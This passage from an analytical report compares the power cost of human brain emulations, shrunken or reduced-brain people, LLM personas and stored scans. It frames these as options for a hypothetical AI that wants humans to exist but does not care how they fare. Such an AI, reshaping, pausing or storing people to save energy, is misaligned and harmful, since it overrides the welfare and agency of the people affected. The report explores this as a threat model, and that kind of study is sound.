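The next table compares the power an emulation would use with the three main figures for a living person: 20 W for the brain, 100 W for the body and 22 MW for an equal share of the Earth's sunlight. The first five rows assume an H100 running its ordinary circuits at full speed, at 9.6 × 10^10 operations per joule. The last five assume the Landauer limit at room temperature, with 100 erasures per operation. A gap above 1 favours the emulation.

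| FLOP/s | Hardware | Power | Gap against 20 W | Gap against 100 W | Gap against 22 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | H100 | 10 kW | 0.002 | 0.01 | 2,100 |
| 10^18 | H100 | 10 MW | 2 × 10^-6 | 10^-5 | 2.1 |
| 1.4 × 10^19 | H100 | 146 MW | 1.4 × 10^-7 | 7 × 10^-7 | 0.15 |
| 10^22 | H100 | 100 GW | 2 × 10^-10 | 10^-9 | 0.0002 |
| 10^25 | H100 | 100,000 GW | 2 × 10^-13 | 10^-12 | 2 × 10^-7 |
| 10^15 | Limit | 0.0003 W | 70,000 | 350,000 | 8 × 10^10 |
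| 10^18 | Limit | 0.3 W | 70 | 350 | 8 × 10^7 |
| 1.4 × 10^19 | Limit | 4 W | 5 | 25 | 5 × 10^6 |
| 10^22 | Limit | 2.9 kW | 0.007 | 0.03 | 7,700 |
| 10^25 | Limit | 2.9 MW | 7 × 10^-6 | 3 × 10^-5 | 7.7 |

The figures cover arithmetic only. The 146 MW in the third row is ten times the 14 MW used earlier because it includes none of Binder's savings. The H100 rows also assume optimistic speeds. At the 0.7 billion operations per joule that CerebroSim achieved, the power in each row would be more than 100 times as high. With the solar panels assumed earlier, the gaps in the last column shrink by a factor of 5.

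On present chips, a living body uses less power than an emulation at every level of detail in the table. At the physical limit, which one uses less depends on the level of detail. An emulation that needed 10^15 FLOP/s would use less than a milliwatt, so the power used by one living body could run hundreds of thousands of them. An emulation that needed 10^22 FLOP/s would use as much power as 29 bodies. An emulation would use the same power as a body at 3.5 × 10^20 FLOP/s, about 25 times the rate needed to emulate a brain with five-compartment neurons.

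That crossing point depends on the number of erasures per operation. With 10,000, it falls to 3.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The five-compartment emulation would then draw 400 W, four times as much as a living person. The version that updates synapses only when spikes arrive, at 3.1 × 10^17 FLOP/s, would draw 9 W, still less than a person. Even on perfect hardware, whether a faithful emulation saves energy could depend on how well its software avoids unnecessary work.

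### Why molecules are expensive to simulate

Even at the Landauer limit, an emulation at Sandberg and Bostrom's level 6 would use 2.9 MW, compared with 20 W for a living brain, because the computer has to calculate changes that simply happen in the brain.

A brain contains roughly 4 × 10^25 water molecules, each of which collides with others trillions of times a second. These collisions use none of the brain's energy supply, because molecules at body temperature move on their own. A computer simulating the collisions has to store numbers, calculate new ones at every step and erase the old ones, and each erasure takes energy.

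The power needed rises quickly with finer detail. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that tracking every molecule would take 10^43 FLOP/s. At 100 erasures per operation, that would require 2.9 × 10^24 W, a little under 1 percent of the Sun's output. A reversible computer could avoid much of this power use, because the laws that govern individual molecules work equally well backwards and the computer could follow them without erasing much. It would still need the 3 × 10^14 terabytes of memory that Sandberg and Bostrom estimate for one person at that level of detail.

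## Smaller bodies, smaller brains and simplified people

An AI could also save energy by keeping people with smaller bodies or fewer neurons, running programs that imitate people without copying their brains, or storing people and hardly ever running them.

### Smaller bodies

Small animals use less energy than big ones, but the saving is smaller than the difference in mass. The physiologist Max Kleiber found in 1932 that an animal's metabolic rate rises roughly as its mass to the power 3/4. For a 70 kg adult who uses 100 W, Kleiber's law becomes:

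*power = 100 W × (mass ÷ 70 kg)^(3/4)*

A person who weighed 7 kg would need 100 W × 0.1^(3/4), or 18 W. With today's proportions, that person would be about 81 cm tall. Removing 90 percent of the mass saves only 82 percent of the power, because each remaining kilogram uses almost twice as much as before.

Liao, Sandberg and Roache (2012), in *Human Engineering and Climate Change*, suggest that people might volunteer to have shorter children to cut greenhouse gas emissions. They calculate that if the average American were 15 cm shorter, men would weigh 23 percent less and women 25 percent less, and their metabolic rates would fall by 15 and 18 percent. They assume that metabolic rate changes linearly with mass, which is reasonable for such a small change. Kleiber's law gives reductions of 18 and 19 percent.

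Smaller people also need less fabric, burn less fuel when they travel, and wear out shoes and carpets more slowly. Liao and colleagues point out that if each family had a fixed allowance of emissions, some families could have more children by having smaller ones. An AI trying to support as many humans as possible on a fixed power supply could likewise support more by making them smaller.

Most of their methods are familiar medicine. Parents using IVF could choose embryos likely to become shorter adults, or doctors could use hormones to end a child's growth early, as they already do for some very tall children. More speculatively, drugs could reduce birth size. A reply, *On the limited appeal of human engineering* (2014), argues that all the methods seem to have highly undesirable consequences. That is a good objection to a climate policy, but it might not deter an AI that wanted humans to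 exist and didn't care how they fared.

The artist Arne Hendriks has campaigned for people to shrink much further, to 50 cm. Liao told Nautilus that anyone so small would "be eaten by cats". An AI could keep cats out of the habitat, but it would still have to fit a brain into such a small body. A 50 cm person with today's proportions would weigh 1.6 kg, only 0.1 kg more than an adult's brain alone.

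### A small body with a full brain

Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, compared brain energy use in six species, from mice to humans. The number of neurons varied 1,213-fold, but the glucose used per neuron varied only 1.4-fold and showed no trend with brain size. Each billion neurons used about 6 kilocalories a day. At that rate, the 86 billion neurons in a human brain use 516 kilocalories a day, or 25 W, compared with the 20 W assumed so far in this report.

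A smaller body doesn't reduce this cost unless it has fewer neurons. If the brain takes 25 W and Kleiber's law applies only to the other 75 W, then:

*power with a full brain = 25 W + 75 W × (mass ÷ 70 kg)^(3/4)*

| Height | Mass | Kleiber's law alone | With a full brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175 cm | 70 kg | 100 W | 100 W |
| 160 cm | 53 kg | 82 W | 86 W |
| 110 cm | 17 kg | 35 W | 51 W |
| 81 cm | 7 kg | 18 W | 38 W |
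| 50 cm | 1.6 kg | 6 W | 30 W, if a brain could fit |

Five-year-olds are a rough check on the 110 cm row, because they are about that tall and their brains have nearly finished growing. A typical five-year-old uses about 900 kilocalories a day at rest, or 44 W, which is 53 percent of the 83 W given earlier for a resting adult. The formula with a full brain predicts 51 percent, while Kleiber's law alone predicts 35 percent. According to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*, the brain takes 44 percent of a five-year-old's resting energy, compared with 20 to 25 percent of an adult's and 3 to 4 percent of most other mammals'. Kleiber's law works for most mammals partly because their brains use so little energy.

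However small the body, a person with a full brain therefore needs at least a fifth of the power that people need now if the brain takes 20 W, or a fourth if it takes 25 W. The real minimum is somewhat higher because the rest of the body also needs power. To make food from bacteria, a habitat would use about 460 W of electricity for an 81 cm person with a full brain, compared with 1,200 W for an adult of normal size.

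Neurons that use less energy would lower the minimum, and some animals have them. *Avian neurons consume three times less glucose than mammalian neurons* (von Eugen, Endepols and colleagues, 2022) reports this saving in pigeons and suggests that bird brains may process information more efficiently. Using energy at a pigeon's rate, 86 billion neurons would need about 8 W. But nobody knows whether a human brain could work with such neurons, and an AI would have to grow new people to find out.

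### Fewer neurons

Removing neurons saves more energy in some parts of the brain than in others. About 80 percent of a person's neurons are in the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement. Herculano-Houzel estimates that a neuron in the cerebral cortex uses nearly 20 times as much energy as one in the cerebellum. By her averages, the cerebellum's 69 billion neurons use about 3 W, while the cortex's 16 billion use 12 W. An AI would therefore have to remove neurons from the cortex, the part people need most for language and planning, to cut a brain's energy use substantially.

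Shrinking a whole brain saves proportionately more energy than shrinking a body. Karbowski (2007), in *Global and regional brain metabolic scaling and its functional consequences*, found that across mammals the brain's energy use scales with its volume to the power 0.86, compared with about 3/4 for the body. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* gives the example of a hundredfold enlargement, which multiplies a brain's energy use by 50 and a body's by 31. By the same scaling, a brain a hundredth of the size would need a fiftieth of the energy.

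Evolution has already produced a small human with a small brain. Archaeologists found the bones of *Homo floresiensis* on the Indonesian island of Flores in 2003. Its brain was 426 cubic centimetres, compared with about 1,300 in modern humans, according to the Royal Society's *Tiny brained Homo floresiensis shared common ancestor with humans* (2013). Kaifu, Kurniawan and colleagues estimate in *Early evolution of small body size in Homo floresiensis* (2024) that the best-preserved individual stood between 102 and 121 cm tall.

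Fossil skulls don't preserve neurons, but if *H. floresiensis* had its neurons packed as densely as ours, it had about 28 billion, close to the 30 billion that Herculano-Houzel estimates for an orangutan. Its brain would then have used about 8 W. If it weighed 30 kg, a common estimate, the rest of its body would have used another 40 W. The total of 48 W is about half of a modern adult's, and the smaller brain accounts for only 17 W of the saving.

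It is much less clear what such a brain could do. *Brain size of Homo floresiensis and its evolutionary implications* (Kubo, Kono and Kaifu, 2013) describes a dispute about the species' ancestry. Some researchers think it shrank from the larger *Homo erectus*, presumably without losing much intelligence, while others think its ancestors already had small brains and so had less intelligence to lose. *Homo floresiensis Contextualized* describes a third group, who thought the bones came from modern humans with conditions such as microcephaly. Kaifu and colleagues have made that hard to believe by describing remains of at least four equally tiny individuals from about 700,000 years ago, long before modern humans existed. They favour descent from *Homo erectus* but say nobody knows how the small brain evolved.

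Archaeologists have found thousands of stone tools beside the bones, along with the remains of *Stegodon*, an extinct relative of elephants that weighed about 570 kg. Many took this as evidence that *H. floresiensis* hunted and cooked big animals. *Hobbit-like humans may have scavenged Komodo dragons’ leftovers to survive* (Strickland, 2026) describes how Elizabeth Grace Veatch and her colleagues tested the idea. They fed a goat carcass to a Komodo dragon at Zoo Atlanta and compared its tooth marks with the marks on the *Stegodon* bones. Most of the marks on the bones resembled the dragon's. According to laSexta's *El ‘hobbit’ de Flores no cazaba ni usaba el fuego*, these were concentrated on the meatiest parts, while the cuts from stone tools were made later and on parts with less meat. Veatch's team concluded that *H. floresiensis* scavenged what the dragons left and ate it raw.

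This weakens the best evidence that a brain a third the size of ours could support the behaviour of larger-brained humans. It doesn't show that *H. floresiensis* couldn't talk or plan, because an intelligent animal might still choose to scavenge from giant lizards' kills. An AI that defined humans by their genus, *Homo*, would count the species as human either way.

A 50 cm person with a brain scaled down in proportion would need only the 6 W that Kleiber's law predicts. But that brain would weigh about 35 grams and have about 2 billion neurons, a third as many as a macaque has.

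### Miniature artificial bodies

An emulation can have a small body without losing any neurons, because its computer doesn't have to be inside its head. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson argues that faster emulations would suit proportionally smaller bodies. His reasoning starts with how quickly limbs can move. A rod fixed at one end and free at the other, like an arm at the shoulder, swings back and forth in a time that depends on its stiffness and shape:

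*time per swing ∝ length² ÷ thickness*

If a rod keeps its proportions as it shrinks, the time it takes to swing back and forth is proportional to its length. An arm a tenth as long can therefore swing ten times as often. Human limbs take more than a tenth of a second per swing, and human reactions also take about a tenth of a second. Hanson thinks these times are similar because a faster brain would use more resources and spend the extra time waiting for the arm. A mind running ten times faster would find a full-sized body sluggish, but a body 17 cm tall would feel about right. A mind running a thousand times faster would suit a body less than 2 mm tall.

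A freely swinging leg behaves like a pendulum, whose period under gravity is proportional to the square root of its length, so a leg a hundredth as long swings only ten times as often. To an emulation running 100 times faster than a person, objects would seem to fall slowly.

Moving a small body takes very little power. If a body is *k* times shorter and its mind runs *k* times faster, its limbs move at the same speed in metres per second. It has 1/*k*³ of the mass but makes *k* times as many movements per second, so the power it needs for movement falls by a factor of *k*². A robot body that needs 100 W for movement at human size needs 0.01 W at a hundredth of the height.

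But a mind uses more power as it speeds up. In an earlier essay, *If Uploads Come First* (1994), Hanson described a body 7 mm tall, with a computer in its head that ran 260 times faster than a brain and drew 16 W. He assumed hardware far beyond today's. If a person's skin were scaled down to fit this body, it would have an area of about 27 square millimetres, so in a vacuum it would have to reach about 1,800 kelvin to radiate 16 W. Hanson joked that such people would glow like Tinkerbell, and suggested they might live underwater to keep cool.

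Shrinking an artificial body, like shrinking a biological one, saves almost no power below a certain size, because nearly all of the power already goes to the mind. An AI whose only goal was to use less power could give its emulations virtual bodies instead.

### Simplified minds

A distilled emulation, the smaller network described earlier, could run on the H100's fastest circuits, which perform about 10^15 operations per second. If it needed that many, it would take one chip and 700 W at full efficiency, or about 1,800 W at the 40 percent efficiency that well-written programs often reach. That is more than a living body uses, but far less than the 14 MW used by the emulation from which it was distilled. It is doubtful that such a network would still resemble the original person after a few years, for the reasons given earlier.

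Language models can imitate people using much less information. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, recruited 1,052 Americans for two-hour interviews with an AI interviewer. To imitate a participant, the program gave a language model the interview transcript, about 6,500 words on average, and prompted it to answer as that person would. The participants also answered a long survey about their attitudes and circumstances, and again two weeks later.

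The agents matched 69 percent of a person's answers. People matched only 81 percent of their own earlier answers, so Park and colleagues divide the first figure by the second and report an accuracy of 85 percent. Agents given only a person's age, sex, race and politics scored 71 percent on the same scale. Most of the score therefore came from general patterns the model had already learned about people, and the interview added 14 percentage points. The agents were less accurate at predicting their human counterparts' behavior in economic games.

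A transcript of that length takes up about 40 kilobytes, while a brain's wiring takes up about 2 petabytes, 50 billion times as much. The transcript leaves out nearly everything the person remembers, so an agent based on it, like the model trained on a diary, would have to make up most of its childhood.

Later work has been less encouraging. Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins" of people from their answers to long questionnaires, then compared the twins with those people in 19 new studies. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between a twin's answers and the person's was only about 0.2. The twins also varied less than the people did. The questionnaires may hold less useful information than an interview, but the result suggests that a persona can do well on a familiar survey and still poorly predict what a particular person will do next.

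Centaur is a model that imitates human choices in general. To build it, Marcel Binz and colleagues trained an existing language model on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, 2025). Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than existing psychological models did, even when the researchers changed the story around a task.

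Critics doubt that Centaur does so by thinking like a person. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall 256 digits in a memory test, where people manage about seven. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Wei Liu and Nai Ding (2025) replaced the instructions for some tasks with an order to give one fixed answer. A person would have obeyed, but in some tasks Centaur still predicted what the original participants had chosen. It had apparently learned patterns in the sequences of answers and relied only partly on the question. In this report's terms, Centaur is a simulation whose outputs did not match a person's in these tests.

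Google's 2025 study of its Gemini assistant gives a price for personas of this kind. The median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours, including cooling and a share of the machines kept idle in reserve. At one prompt a minute:

*0.24 watt-hours × 60 prompts per hour = 14 W*

That is a seventh of what a living body uses. Unlike a living person, a persona that nobody is talking to uses no energy beyond what it takes to store its text, so at one prompt an hour its average power falls to 0.24 W.

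The figure could be too low for a persona that thinks hard. Park's agents reread a whole interview for every question, which makes their prompts longer than most. *How Hungry is AI?* (Jegham et al., 2025) estimates that some reasoning models used more than 33 watt-hours for one long prompt. One such prompt a minute would draw about 2,000 W. But Google says the energy for its median prompt fell 33-fold in a year.

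### Slowed, paused and stored people

A stored emulation uses only the energy needed to keep its data intact. An LTO-9 tape cartridge, a common type, holds 18 terabytes, so one person's wiring would fill about 120 of them. Tapes on a shelf draw no power, but they decay, so the AI might copy them every 30 years. If one drive reads at 400 megabytes a second while another writes, and each draws 30 W, copying the full set takes two months. Averaged over 30 years, that is about 0.3 W.

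Storage could also be very small. Yaniv Erlich and Dina Zielinski showed in 2017 that DNA can hold about 215 petabytes per gram. At that density, 2 petabytes would fit in about a hundredth of a gram of DNA, which would last thousands of years if kept cold and dry.

These figures depend on the AI knowing which details to keep. If it didn't, it might store the original images of the brain in case it had missed something, which would take about 10^21 bytes at a resolution of 10 nanometres. If the images were stored on tape, recopying them would use about 160 kW on average, more than 1,000 times what a living body uses. Stored in DNA, they would weigh only about 5 kg. If the AI instead preserved the brain and scanned it later, as suggested earlier, a permanently shaded place in space would keep the brain frozen without a refrigerator.

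Doctors already pause human development by freezing embryos, which have a complete human genome but no neurons. In July 2025 an Ohio couple had a son from an embryo frozen in 1994.

An AI that wanted stored people to have some life could run them occasionally. An emulation that draws 14 MW while running could run for about three and a half minutes a year and average 100 W, the same as a living body, including 10 W for loading it from tape and saving it again. Its thoughts would seem normal to it, but it would take about 12 million years to experience 80 years of life.

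### What each option leaves out

To compare these options fairly, the table counts food as the electricity needed to make it, using the earlier estimate that 100 W of bacterial food takes 1,200 W. The personas and the distilled mind run on present-day hardware, but Hanson's 7 mm body doesn't.

| Option | Food | Electricity | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled mind at 10^15 FLOP/s | None | 1,800 W | The body and the brain's inner workings |
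| Adult of today's size | 100 W | 1,200 W | Nothing |
| Adult 15 cm shorter | 82 to 85 W | About 1,000 W | Some height and strength |
| 110 cm person with a full brain | 51 W | 610 W | An adult's strength and reach |
| *Homo floresiensis* | 48 W | 580 W | Two-thirds of the neurons, and an unknown amount of thought |
| 81 cm person with a full brain | 38 W | 460 W | Nine-tenths of the body |
| 50 cm person with a brain in proportion | 6 W | 72 W | About 98 percent of the neurons |
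| Emulation in a 7 mm body | None | 16 W | A biological body, and a shared pace of life with ordinary people |
| Persona, one prompt a minute | None | 14 W | The body, most memories, and any activity between prompts |
| Scan on tape | None | 0.3 W | All thought and experience |
| Persona, one prompt an hour | None | 0.24 W | The same as above, with longer gaps |
| Scan in DNA, or a frozen embryo in space | None | Close to 0 W | All thought and experience, and in the embryo's case the brain |

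The largest savings come from leaving out parts of the brain or its workings. Biological options that keep a full brain save less than a factor of four, and saving more requires removing neurons. On present computers, a mind draws less power than a living body only if it drops most of the original brain's workings or is switched off most of the time. Better hardware could make these cuts unnecessary, since at the physical limit even a five-compartment emulation might need only 4 W for its arithmetic.

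How much electricity an AI could save with what exists today therefore depends on what counts as human under its preference. If a human must have a living body and a full-sized human brain, making people 81 cm tall would save about 60 percent. If any member of the genus *Homo* counts, *H. floresiensis* would save about half, which is less because its body was bigger. If something that answers questions roughly as a person would is enough, the saving is about 99 percent, and if a record of someone who once lived is enough, the AI can switch off nearly everything.
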